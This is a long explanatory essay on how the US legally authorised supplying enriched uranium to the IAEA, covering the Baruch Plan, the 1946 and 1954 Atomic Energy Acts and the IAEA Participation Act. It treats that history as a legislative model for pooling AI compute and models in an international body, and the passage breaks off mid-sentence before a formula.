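# US supply of nuclear materials and technology to the IAEA as a legal precedent for pooling AI assets

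## Background: the materials, the laws and the agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, best known for its inspectors, who check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its founders also intended states with enriched uranium to put some of it at the agency's disposal, so that the agency could supply it to states that had none. The United States made by far the largest offer, and between 1954 and 1959 Congress and the Eisenhower administration created the legal permissions it required. This is a worked example for a similar question that now comes up about artificial intelligence. If governments set up an international AI organisation, could the United States lawfully give it computing power, trained models or know-how, and what would Congress have to enact first?

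### Uranium and the 20% line

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in weight but hardly at all in chemistry. More than 99% of it is uranium-238. *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), a primer from the US Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy, puts the share of uranium-235 at 0.7%. Uranium-235 is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Most power reactors need a higher proportion of it than natural uranium contains, and raising that proportion is called enrichment. Ordinary reactor fuel is 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium is around 90%.

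Enrichment is the hard step because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically. A plant has to separate them using a weight difference of about 1%, and each pass gains so little that it must be repeated many hundreds of times. In the early 1950s very few governments had such plants. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. According to *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, enriching natural uranium to 5%, as for reactor fuel, takes 70% of the effort needed to make bomb material. This is because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed in reaching 5%. A kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 20 kg of uranium at 5%, and a little over 1 kg at 90%.

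A state that receives enriched uranium also receives the enrichment work done on it, so American officials counted their offers in contained uranium-235, the weight of that isotope in the material (100 kg of uranium enriched to 20% holds 20 kg). A bomb can also be made without enrichment, using plutonium, which forms when uranium sits in a reactor and can be chemically separated from the used fuel. The legal definitions cover both routes. In American statute, "special nuclear material" means plutonium, uranium-233 (another isotope made in reactors) and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Special Nuclear Material*. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, has a near-equivalent term, "special fissionable material". Both terms include uranium enriched even slightly above the natural level.

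The figure of 20% appears in neither definition. It marks the border between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and it has an odd history, which Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced to a memorandum of 1954. The National Security Council had decided that August to support the building of research reactors abroad, with fuel of less than weapons grade, and nobody had officially settled what weapons grade was. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then ran American nuclear work, had to propose something. Relying on information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, he took uranium of up to 10% to be safe in any quantity. For richer material he gave a rough formula for the smallest amount that could produce an explosion of one kiloton:

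M = 2 / C^1.7

Here M is the total weight of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction that is uranium-235. The formula gives 2.3 kg for fuel enriched to 93% and about 31 kg for fuel enriched to 20%. Hafstad recommended treating uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% as harmless so long as no country held more than the formula's amount. He could have set the limit at 10%, but using 20% fuel was only a small handicap for reactor designers, who would need just 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than American research reactors used.

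The rule therefore limited both enrichment and quantity. The quantity limit failed almost at once, because a single research reactor of a popular American type held 20 to 30 kg in its core before refuelling. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapon-grade fuel for research reactors, almost 18 tons by 1978. That year it started a programme to develop low-enriched replacements. The 20% enrichment figure came back into use without the limit on how much a country could hold.

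Specialists now dispute the 20% limit, because many new reactor designs call for hundreds or thousands of kilograms of fuel enriched to just under that level. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Science* that anyone with enough uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred to 1,000 kg at 19.75% could match or exceed the Hiroshima bomb. Their estimate rests on open sources, since the weapons-test data are secret. They would restrict power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12%, and they asked for an official review. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a note from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, reports that the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration was finalising plans to commission one from the National Academies. Although the technical data are secret, the history shows fairly clearly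 that 20% was a compromise with reactor cost from the start.

### The agency and its two governing bodies

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, saying that governments with stockpiles of uranium and fissionable material should contribute jointly to it. Brown and Glaser describe the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, as partly a propaganda exercise and partly an opening for American reactor manufacturers. They add that Eisenhower expected equal donations to burden the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the Soviet stockpile was smaller. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, reasonably objected in 1954 that spreading power reactors would also spread bomb material, but the Soviet Union still joined the agency.

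Under the Statute, the agency is to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, act as a go-between when one member supplies another, and run safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has put supplied material to military use. Any state can join if the existing members approve, whether or not it belongs to the UN. Timor-Leste recently became the 182nd member, according to *Southern Africa*, an allAfrica news report on the agency's annual conference of September 2026.

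Every member has a seat and one vote in the General Conference. The conference approves the budget, admits members, elects part of the Board and votes on amendments to the Statute. It can discuss anything within the agency's scope, but on most matters it can only make recommendations.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members and meets about five times a year. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*, the Board examines the programme and budget before the Conference votes, approves safeguards agreements and appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval. Under the Statute, it also considers each request for materials and decides how the agency uses what members have contributed. Its make-up favours states with something to contribute. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading member of any region not represented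 among the ten, and the Conference elects another 22 members by regional quota. No member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two thirds. States have argued over these seats since the agency was founded, and *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the seven decades of negotiation.

The AEC and the State Department were early critics of the division of labour. In a 1959 progress report, which James Lay passed to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), they complained that the agency's staff had to bring even minor administrative matters to the Board. They thought the flaw lay in the Statute but that it would be unwise to press for a change.

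### Four kinds of legal instrument

American uranium can reach a foreign reactor through the IAEA only if four kinds of legal instrument are in place, each more specific than the one above it.

A treaty created the IAEA. The United States joined in 1957, after the president signed the treaty, at least two thirds of the senators voting consented, and the president ratified it. The treaty alone does not transfer any uranium to the agency. Under Article IX, members "may" supply whatever quantities they think advisable, and they notify the agency of what they are prepared to supply in conformity with their own laws. Each member's legislature therefore decides whether supply is permitted.

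Congress gives that permission by statute, here mainly the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. An act of Congress needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature (or enough votes to override a veto). In American law a treaty and a statute have equal rank, and where they conflict the later one normally prevails. Congress also provided in the Atomic Energy Acts that an "international arrangement", its term for a treaty or other international agreement approved by the Senate or Congress, can override parts of those Acts.

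Section 123 of the 1954 Act requires an agreement for cooperation before the United States supplies nuclear material abroad. The executive branch negotiates the agreement, usually with a single country, and Congress reviews it. The Congressional Record's *Third Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* reproduces a message from President Obama that shows how the review now works. In January 2014 he sent Congress an amendment to the agreement with the IAEA, with an assessment of its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, the views of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, and his own determination that the agreement would not pose an unreasonable risk to the common defence. Congress then had thirty days of continuous session for consultation, followed by sixty for review. Congress can stop an agreement in that time by passing a joint resolution against it, which the president can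 veto.

The agreement for cooperation sets the framework for supply agreements, which are contracts usually made between the United States, the IAEA and the receiving state for a specific quantity and project. A supply agreement can settle more than quantity and price. According to Obama's message, the United States may transfer sensitive nuclear technology under the IAEA agreement only if a supply agreement or an amendment specifically provides for it. A supply agreement cannot authorize transfers of Restricted Data, the legal category of secret information on nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and its use for energy, because the agreement for cooperation excludes them.

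### Dates

- 1946: In June Bernard Baruch presents to the UN an American plan for international ownership of atomic energy, which fails. In August President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which the United States largely closes its nuclear programme to other countries.
- 8 December 1953: Eisenhower proposes an international agency in his speech to the General Assembly.
- 30 August 1954: A new Atomic Energy Act replaces the old one and allows supply abroad under agreements for cooperation.
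- 1956: Eisenhower offers the future agency about 5,000 kg of uranium-235. In October the Statute opens for signature.
- 1957: The Statute enters into force on 29 July, after the eighteen ratifications that the IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) mentions. In August Congress passes the IAEA Participation Act, which governs the American part in the agency.
- 11 May 1959: The United States and the IAEA sign their agreement for cooperation, under which the agency can draw on the 1956 offer. On the same day, as the report that Lay forwarded notes, the Soviet Union signs for 50 kg and the United Kingdom for 20 kg.
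- 12 February 1974 and 14 January 1980: The parties amend and extend the agreement.
- 29 January 2014: Obama sends Congress the third amendment, which would add 40 years and bring the total term to 95.

### What pooling can mean

In writing on international control, "pooling" nuclear material, or now AI, often refers to any of three legal positions. Pooled ownership means the common body holds title. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned the output of every plant making dangerous quantities of bomb material. Pooled custody means the body physically holds and guards the asset, whoever owns it, as when an IAEA member stores its contribution in the agency's depots. Pooled allocation means the body decides who gets the asset. For example, an IAEA member may keep its contribution in its own stores but must deliver it to another member when the agency asks.

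A government can transfer title, possession and the power to allocate separately. For example, it could let an international body allocate uranium that stayed in the government's own vault until delivery, and its legislature might well accept that more readily than a transfer of title. Much of the law of 1954 to 1959 deals with which of the three the United States was giving up, and when.

People who propose an international body for AI often cite the IAEA, usually for its inspectors. Its role as a supplier of nuclear materials is less familiar but may fit better if the body is to do more than inspect. A few states and companies hold most of the computing hardware and the strongest models, other states want access, and the holders worry about misuse. Enriched uranium was in roughly the same position in 1954. The nuclear laws are a precedent only in the loose sense of a legislative model,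 because they do not bind later Congresses the way a court decision may bind later judges. They are evidence that Congress once authorised the transfer of scarce, militarily valuable assets to an international body, and a drafter can study the order in which it gave the permissions and the conditions it attached. They cannot establish that the arrangement was wise, or that states would use a similar one for AI. The assets also differ. In 1954 the US government owned all the special nuclear material in the country, whereas private companies own most of what an AI body would want. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a reactor uses it up, while anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them.

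## International ownership: the Baruch Plan and the 1946 Act

The first American plan for international control of atomic energy went much further than the supply arrangements of the 1950s. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the world's enrichment plants and bomb material, including America's. Congress never voted on the proposal, but the Atomic Energy Act it passed that summer shows what the president would have needed from Congress before he could hand anything over.

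In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission a month later, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written for its lessons about AI and other new technologies. (The UN commission was separate from the AEC, the American agency with almost the same name.) The American delegate needed a proposal to take to the commission, so James Byrnes, the secretary of state, gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three industrial executives. In March 1946, after about seven weeks, the consultants delivered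 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

### Why inspection would not be enough

Like most people who thought about the problem at the time, the consultants first imagined a treaty outlawing the bomb, enforced by international inspectors. They unanimously abandoned the idea because the same mines, plants and reactors can be used to produce either electricity or bombs. Inspectors would find activities that were lawful in themselves and would have to judge the government's intentions.

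Inspection would also be an enormous task. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant (one type of enrichment plant), who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, since they could not look for a plant that used a process they had never heard of. But engineers who knew that much would be unlikely to want a career in auditing. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat first.

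The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments and giving them to an international Atomic Development Authority. Anyone else who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever the purpose, so an inspector would only have to find the mine or plant. This is a good argument, but it assumes that someone would find it. The consultants thought a bomb programme was too large to hide, yet the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The comparison is a little unfair, because the authority's geologists would have had a right of entry that American intelligence lacked.

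### What the authority would own, license and inspect

Barnard and colleagues counted an activity as dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from it. The authority would have a monopoly on those activities. States and companies could do most other things, some under licence.

| Activity | The authority's part | Left to states and companies |
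|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Owns or leases the deposits, does all the work, owns the stocks | Nothing |
| Enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium | Builds, owns and runs them | Use of the surplus heat and electricity |
| Research on atomic explosives | Sole right | Nothing |
| Power reactors burning denatured fuel | Reviews designs, leases the fuel, visits often | Building and running them |
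| Small reactors for research and isotopes | Licenses them, leases the fuel, inspects lightly | Building and running them |
| Radioactive tracers and most other research | Does some of its own | Free |

The authority would have had ownership, custody and the power of allocation over everything dangerous. When it leased fuel to a national reactor, it would have given up custody but kept ownership and the power of allocation. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one to make its fuel, so the authority would have generated roughly half of all civilian atomic power.

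The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed no large-scale inspection except of raw materials. The international authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors to give advice, and would notice in passing if something was wrong. If the authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government for access.

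The division between safe and dangerous depended heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope so that it could still run a reactor but would not explode. The consultants admitted that a country with a complex plant could remove the denaturant, and guessed that the country would need two or three years to get a few bombs from the fuel of one power reactor. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. That seems right for plutonium but too harsh for uranium, because the 20% limit is based on diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238.

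The consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants and stocks among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. They did not expect guards to protect a plant from the country it stood in. In 1946 all the large plants were American, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions.

### The order of the handover

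The consultants fixed only the first step of the timetable. The authority had to begin by surveying and taking control of uranium and thorium, because everything else depended on that, and they left the rest to negotiation. Acheson's committee, in its covering letter, sketched four points at which the United States would release information:

1. During the UN talks it would release enough theory for other governments to judge whether the proposals could work. The committee thought this might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.
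2. When the authority came into being, it would receive most of the remaining science, without the engineering know-how or the design of the bomb.
3. When the authority was ready to run plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
4. Last of all, when it took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

Physical assets would follow in the same general order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists what the United States would have to give up: its ore, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium-235 and plutonium, its stocks of undenatured material, its bombs, and the laboratory at Los Alamos. Some of these would shut, some would pass to the authority, and some would continue while other countries got equivalents. The report set no dates, and its covering letter left the American government to decide,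 "under its constitutional processes", how long it would go on making bombs. The consultants also did not settle whether the existing bombs would go to the UN or be scrapped. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was deliberate, since supporters of international control disagreed about these points.

At least some of these plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway. The consultants offered this to reassure Americans, but it was also an obvious reason for the Soviet Union to refuse.

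### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, as delegate to the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He presented his own on 14 June 1946, opening with "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

Baruch kept the authority but made the plan tougher. An article from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the March version as relying on transparency and cooperation for enforcement. If a country seized a plant, the others would see it in time to act. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no permanent member could use it to protect itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also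 moved mining and refining to private industry and limited the authority's ownership or management to "activities potentially dangerous to world security". That phrase alone would not have excluded mining, because the consultants had counted mining as dangerous.

The argument that followed was mostly about the veto, which probably did not deserve so much attention. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought it was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond as they chose, including by declaring war, and the Council's voting rules would not make a war any easier. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto mattered a great deal, which left him little room to give way.

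Wallace's other objection was better. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and the plan asked it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as one of Baruch's changes, and as a hidden American veto. But the March text already put control of raw materials first and left the American plants and bombs for later. The consultants did add that every participating nation, including the United States, must give the authority all it knew about raw materials. Baruch's version may have been less reciprocal, but most of Wallace's objection applies to both versions.

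Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. A treaty would ban the making and use of atomic weapons, and the United States would destroy its own within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violation would be a "crime against humanity", punished under each country's domestic law. Two UN committees, one for exchanging information and one for ensuring compliance, would work under the Security Council with the veto intact. The plan was close to the one the consultants had rejected in March because it relied mainly on national good faith to uphold a ban. It would also have required the Americans to disarm before any inspections took place, and historians doubt that Moscow expected them to agree.

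In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council had only eleven members then, so a vote involving twelve must have been the commission's. The abstentions were enough to defeat the plan, because it could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Council, where it would have gone next. According to a 2026 forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

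### Why it failed

The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study printed in the 1970s, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. Others doubt that it was serious, including the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants meant what they wrote, but that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

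There is plenty of evidence that Washington did not want a deal enough to make the concessions it required. Officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves usually predicted twenty. Few of them knew how many bombs the United States had, and one war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 when there were about seven. Stalin had been committed to building a bomb since August 1945 and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

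Even with goodwill on both sides, inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and any sequence of stages would have left one side more vulnerable than the other for a time. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that several of these causes would each have been enough. Their evidence strongly supports Stalin's refusal and the problem of stages as sufficient causes, but the case for Baruch's alterations is weaker. The commission voted only on his version, so nobody can say how Moscow would have responded to the consultants' version, though Stalin's dislike of inspectors would have applied to both.

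### What the 1946 Act would have allowed

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech and while the talks were still going on. The Act, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976), closed almost every route by which the United States could have shared nuclear materials or technology. Section 5 gave the AEC title to all fissionable material in the country, forbade anyone to export it, and forbade the AEC to distribute it to a foreign government or for use outside American jurisdiction. The last restriction would also have applied to an international authority. Section 4 made the AEC the sole owner of any plant big enough to produce material for a bomb. Section 10 barred exchanges with other nations about the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective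 and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive use were in place. It also provided that anyone who passed on secret atomic data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Under section 8, on international arrangements, any provision of the Act that conflicts with an arrangement made after the Act became law is "deemed to be of no further force or effect". The AEC must also give "maximum effect" to the policies such an arrangement contains.

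The president could not have carried out the plan alone. If he had signed an executive agreement to transfer Oak Ridge to the authority, every prohibition would have stayed in force, because section 8 recognises only arrangements that the Senate or Congress has approved. The wartime understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill on atomic cooperation did not qualify, because it predated the Act and was unknown to most of Washington, so neither body had approved it. But if two thirds of the senators voting had approved a treaty setting up the authority, the bans on giving it uranium and plants would have lapsed wherever they conflicted with the treaty, without Congress having to amend the Act. The House of Representatives would have voted only on the money.

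Information is a harder case. Section 8 covers "any provision" of the Act, which must include the ban in section 10, so on the plain wording a treaty that obliged the United States to disclose its industrial know-how would have made the joint resolution unnecessary. But section 8 applies only where the treaty and the Act conflict. If the treaty had left disclosure to each government's judgement, or made it subject to national law, as the IAEA's Statute later did for contributions of material, the United States could have obeyed both the treaty and the ban, and the ban would have stayed in force. A careful drafter would have avoided the question by having both houses approve the agreement in a resolution that also contained the finding about safeguards.

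The first stage of the plan had a worse problem, because the consultants wanted the United States to release some secret information during the talks, before there was a treaty for section 8 to apply to. They said that much of this information concerned constructive applications. Section 10 allowed such an exchange only after Congress had found that safeguards existed, and the purpose of the talks was to create them. The AEC could clear data for publication if it decided that this would not harm the common defence, and the same section encouraged the free exchange of science. The government could therefore have published general theory, but it could not have discussed reactor engineering privately with the other delegations. In section 1, the statement of purposes, Congress referred more loosely to sharing industrial information as soon as safeguards "can be devised", but the operative ban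 in section 10 required them to exist already.

An arrangement counts by definition only while it is "in full force and effect", so the prohibitions would presumably have returned if the authority had collapsed. That would have stopped further uranium shipments, but it would not have recovered a bomb design already shared.

Acheson's committee seems to have expected something like this, since it wrote in its letter that national legislatures would have to act on whatever the UN recommended. Byrnes had already learned the risk of leaving legislators out when he kept some powerful, sceptical congressmen out of his atomic diplomacy in late 1945 and they undermined it.

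### Lessons for other technologies

One of the nine lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw is that a radical scheme can become official policy if the technology is frightening enough and the times are unsettled. This was true of the executive branch, which publicly offered to give up the US monopoly. But the only law Congress enacted on the question in those months kept the monopoly in place until Congress or the Senate decided otherwise. The lesson therefore describes support for a proposal, which is much easier to win than support for a transfer. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that such support can be tenuous and cynical, and that the backing of "realists", people who think first of national power, may be essential and may not last.

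They also argue that secrecy damaged policy, because Groves could use what only he knew to persuade Truman that the American lead would last. This is partly right. The consultants, who had full access to the facts, were more cautious than Groves and estimated that the monopoly would last five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union ended it more than a year before their lower figure. Better access would have improved the estimate, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

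They conclude that the domestic fight over the Atomic Energy Act did international control more harm than good. It split opinion along party lines, took up time that scientists might have spent improving the plan, and encouraged appointments, like Baruch's, made with Congress in mind. One small benefit was Section 8, in which a Congress unwilling to share anything still allowed a later agreement to override the Act's prohibitions. Congress gave up nothing at the time by including it.

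Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about the analogy with AI. They studied a single case, with much better sources for Washington than for Moscow. They note that private companies dominate AI and that AI is harder to verify from outside than nuclear work. Some of the differences favour cooperation, since they think the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other and had more directly opposed interests than those of today. They also wrote in 2021 that AI was more open than nuclear technology had been, which is still true of much of the science but less so of the model weights that would be most valuable to a pooling scheme.

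## How Congress authorized the transfers

The 1946 Act banned the supply of fissionable material to any foreign government or international body, and only a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress could lift the ban. In 1954 Congress replaced it with a conditional permission. It took five more years and four separate decisions before the AEC could lawfully deliver uranium to the IAEA:

1. In August 1954 Congress allowed the AEC to supply other nations, and allowed the president to take the United States into an international pool.
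2. In 1957 the Senate consented to the IAEA's Statute and the president ratified it.
3. In August 1957 Congress set the quantity that the AEC could supply to the agency, and the price.
4. In 1959 the executive branch concluded an agreement for cooperation with the agency, on terms that Congress had prescribed in 1954.

### Who owned the uranium

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept the government monopoly Congress had created in 1946. Under section 52, all special nuclear material within American jurisdiction "shall be the property of the United States", and the government paid a fair price to anyone else who lawfully produced it. Congress found that government title was essential to the common defence "while such special nuclear material is within the United States", which left room for sales abroad. Domestic licences had to keep title with the government at all times, but Congress attached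 no such condition to foreign supply. So for ten years a foreign government could in principle buy American enriched uranium outright, while an American electricity company could only hold it under licence.

Public ownership made the later transfer to the IAEA much simpler because Congress did not have to buy uranium from companies or overcome their objections. Each year, the president had to determine in writing how much special nuclear material the AEC would produce and how much it could distribute at home and abroad.

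The government's monopoly ended on 26 August 1964, when Congress repealed section 52 along with the finding about title and the licence condition. Under the current text of the Act, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), private owners need a licence to hold, transfer or export special nuclear material, and the government can "take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" any of it if it pays just compensation. In 1954 Congress had given the AEC the power to acquire the material only outside the United States, since the government already owned all of it inside the country. After 1964 Congress could still have stocked a pool from the government's reserves, but it would have had to pay for anything beyond them.

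### How sections 54, 123 and 124 fit together

Section 57 of the 1954 Act prohibited any person from exporting special nuclear material, and barred the AEC from distributing it for use outside American jurisdiction except under section 54. Section 54 authorized the AEC to supply "any nation" that had an agreement for cooperation under section 123.

Section 123 required three steps before the AEC could begin to cooperate. First, the AEC sent the president a proposed agreement, which had to state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation. In it, the other party had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed security safeguards, keep the material out of weapons and any other military use, and not pass it to unauthorised people or beyond its own jurisdiction except as the agreement allowed. The president then had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote the common defence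 and would not put it at unreasonable risk. Finally, the agreement had to lie before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a body of members from both houses, for thirty days while Congress was in session.

The committee had no formal power to reject an agreement. The thirty days gave it advance notice, and if it objected strongly enough, it could ask Congress to block the agreement by law. But the AEC depended on the committee for its legislation, so the committee probably had more influence than its formal powers alone would have given it.

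Sections 54 and 123 alone would not have covered the IAEA, because an international agency is not a nation. Congress dealt with this in section 124, headed "International Atomic Pool", which allowed the president to enter into "an international arrangement with a group of nations" for non-military cooperation in atomic energy. He could "thereafter" cooperate with that group under the Act's supply provisions, but only through an agreement for cooperation that met section 123.

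Under Section 124, the United States first had to join the pool through an international arrangement. It then had to make an agreement for cooperation with the pool, with the same guarantees, presidential finding and waiting period as for a single country. Joining did not entitle the pool to any uranium, and the AEC could not supply a pool that the United States had not joined.

Section 124 let the president join a pool through an international arrangement, but he could not complete one alone. As in 1946, Congress defined international arrangements to include only treaties and agreements that it had approved. The definition, in section 11, also excluded agreements for cooperation. Without that exclusion, the executive branch might have claimed that an agreement could override the Act after only lying before a committee for thirty days.

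The opening words of section 123 originally covered cooperation with "any nation or regional defense organization" but not with a group of nations, and the definition of an agreement for cooperation had the same gap. Section 124 filled it by referring to section 123 by number. Congress has since added "group of nations" to sections 54 and 123, but not to the definition. The gap seems harmless, but a drafter who wants to allow supply to an international body would do better to name such bodies wherever nations appear.

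Besides uranium-235, the provisions listed in Section 124 covered natural uranium and thorium, radioactive by-products, reactor licensing and, under separate rules, some Restricted Data on civil uses. Congress enacted these provisions eight months after Eisenhower's speech and almost three years before the IAEA existed. It did not name an organisation, a quantity or a sum of money, which may explain why it could act so early.

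### The override clause

Section 121 of the 1954 Act carried forward the most generous provision of the 1946 Act. Under it, any provision of the Act or action of the AEC has no force "to the extent and during the time" that it conflicts with an international arrangement made after the Act. The 1946 Act had only implied, through a definition, that its prohibitions would return if the arrangement ended, and the 1954 wording made this explicit. Section 122 repeats the 1946 Act's instruction about the policies in such arrangements. Both sections remain in force, almost unchanged, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

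The IAEA's Statute is an international arrangement in this sense because the United States joined it as a treaty. But it overrode very little US law. It lets each member decide, under its own laws, how much nuclear material to supply, so a US limit on that amount does not conflict with it.

Both houses of Congress had to pass legislation before the United States could supply anything substantial, because the Statute did not oblige it to deliver a stated quantity. A treaty with such an obligation would have overridden any lower limit in the Act without a vote in the House, as a treaty on the Baruch Plan could have done under the 1946 Act.

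### Joining on conditions

Eisenhower's 1956 offer was a political promise, made before the Senate had consented to the Statute and before Congress had authorised any supply to the agency. The House had no vote on joining because the Statute was a treaty, but it did vote on the terms of American participation. Congress set those terms in an ordinary act, *Public Law 85-177* (1957), known as the IAEA Participation Act. Eisenhower signed it on 28 August 1957, about a month after the Statute came into force.

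Under section 2 the president appoints, with the Senate's consent, a representative and a deputy who serve at his pleasure and sit on the Board of Governors. Section 3 requires American participation to be consistent with the agency's purposes and with the policy of the Atomic Energy Act, in which the common defence is the "paramount objective". The president must report to Congress at least once a year. The State Department and the AEC also had to keep the Joint Committee and the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees informed.

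Under section 4, American representatives must "at all times, act in accordance with the instructions of the President", and they cast every vote as he instructs. The Board decides how the agency uses what members contribute, so an American governor helps to allocate American uranium. Congress gave the president, whom it could question afterwards, full responsibility for instructing that governor, rather than letting the governor use independent judgement or keeping some of the power for itself. The president's instructions bind only one vote on the Board, however, so he had to rely on the agreement for cooperation to protect American interests if other members outvoted him.

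In section 5, Congress authorized the State Department to pay the US share of the agency's expenses, as apportioned by the agency. It set no maximum, authorizing "such sums as may be necessary", although Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The same act set a strict limit on uranium, so Congress was evidently more worried about material than about dues.

Section 8 deals with the risk that the organisation might change after the United States joined. Under Article XVIII of the Statute, an amendment can bind every member once two thirds have accepted it. If the Senate formally refuses its consent to an adopted amendment and notifies the president, he loses his authority under sections 2 to 5. He can then no longer appoint representatives, direct how they vote or pay dues, except as needed to settle commitments and leave in an orderly way.

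The Senate would have to hold a vote for this to happen, because section 8 does not apply if senators fail to act. But consent to a treaty needs two thirds, so a third of the Senate could probably bring about the refusal, though not necessarily the notification. Section 8 also does not mention section 7, which permits the supply of uranium. On a literal reading, that permission would have survived the end of participation, though it is hard to imagine a president using it then.

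### The price and the ceiling

Section 7 of the Participation Act added three rules to section 54 of the Atomic Energy Act.

The AEC had to charge foreign recipients at least its published domestic price. It could give material away for peaceful research or medical therapy, but only up to $10,000 worth per calendar year to one nation or $50,000 worth to any group of nations. Eisenhower had spoken in 1953 of contributions, but Congress mainly authorized a reserved right to buy. The 1959 agreement contained the detailed terms.

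The AEC could also supply the IAEA, or any other group of nations, only in the amounts and for the periods that Congress authorised. Congress put no such limit on sales to a single country, so the executive branch could sell more uranium to one government than to the agency without new legislation. John Erlewine, the AEC's general manager, explained the limit in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation 1974* (1974). In 1957 both the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, were just starting, and nobody knew how American cooperation with them would develop. This was a fair reason for caution at the start but a weaker one for keeping the limit long afterwards.

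Congress then used the same section to authorise a first quantity for the IAEA. It consisted of 5,000 kg of contained uranium-235, plus as much special nuclear material as all other members together made available by 1 July 1960. If x is the total that the others offered, the American ceiling in kilograms was:

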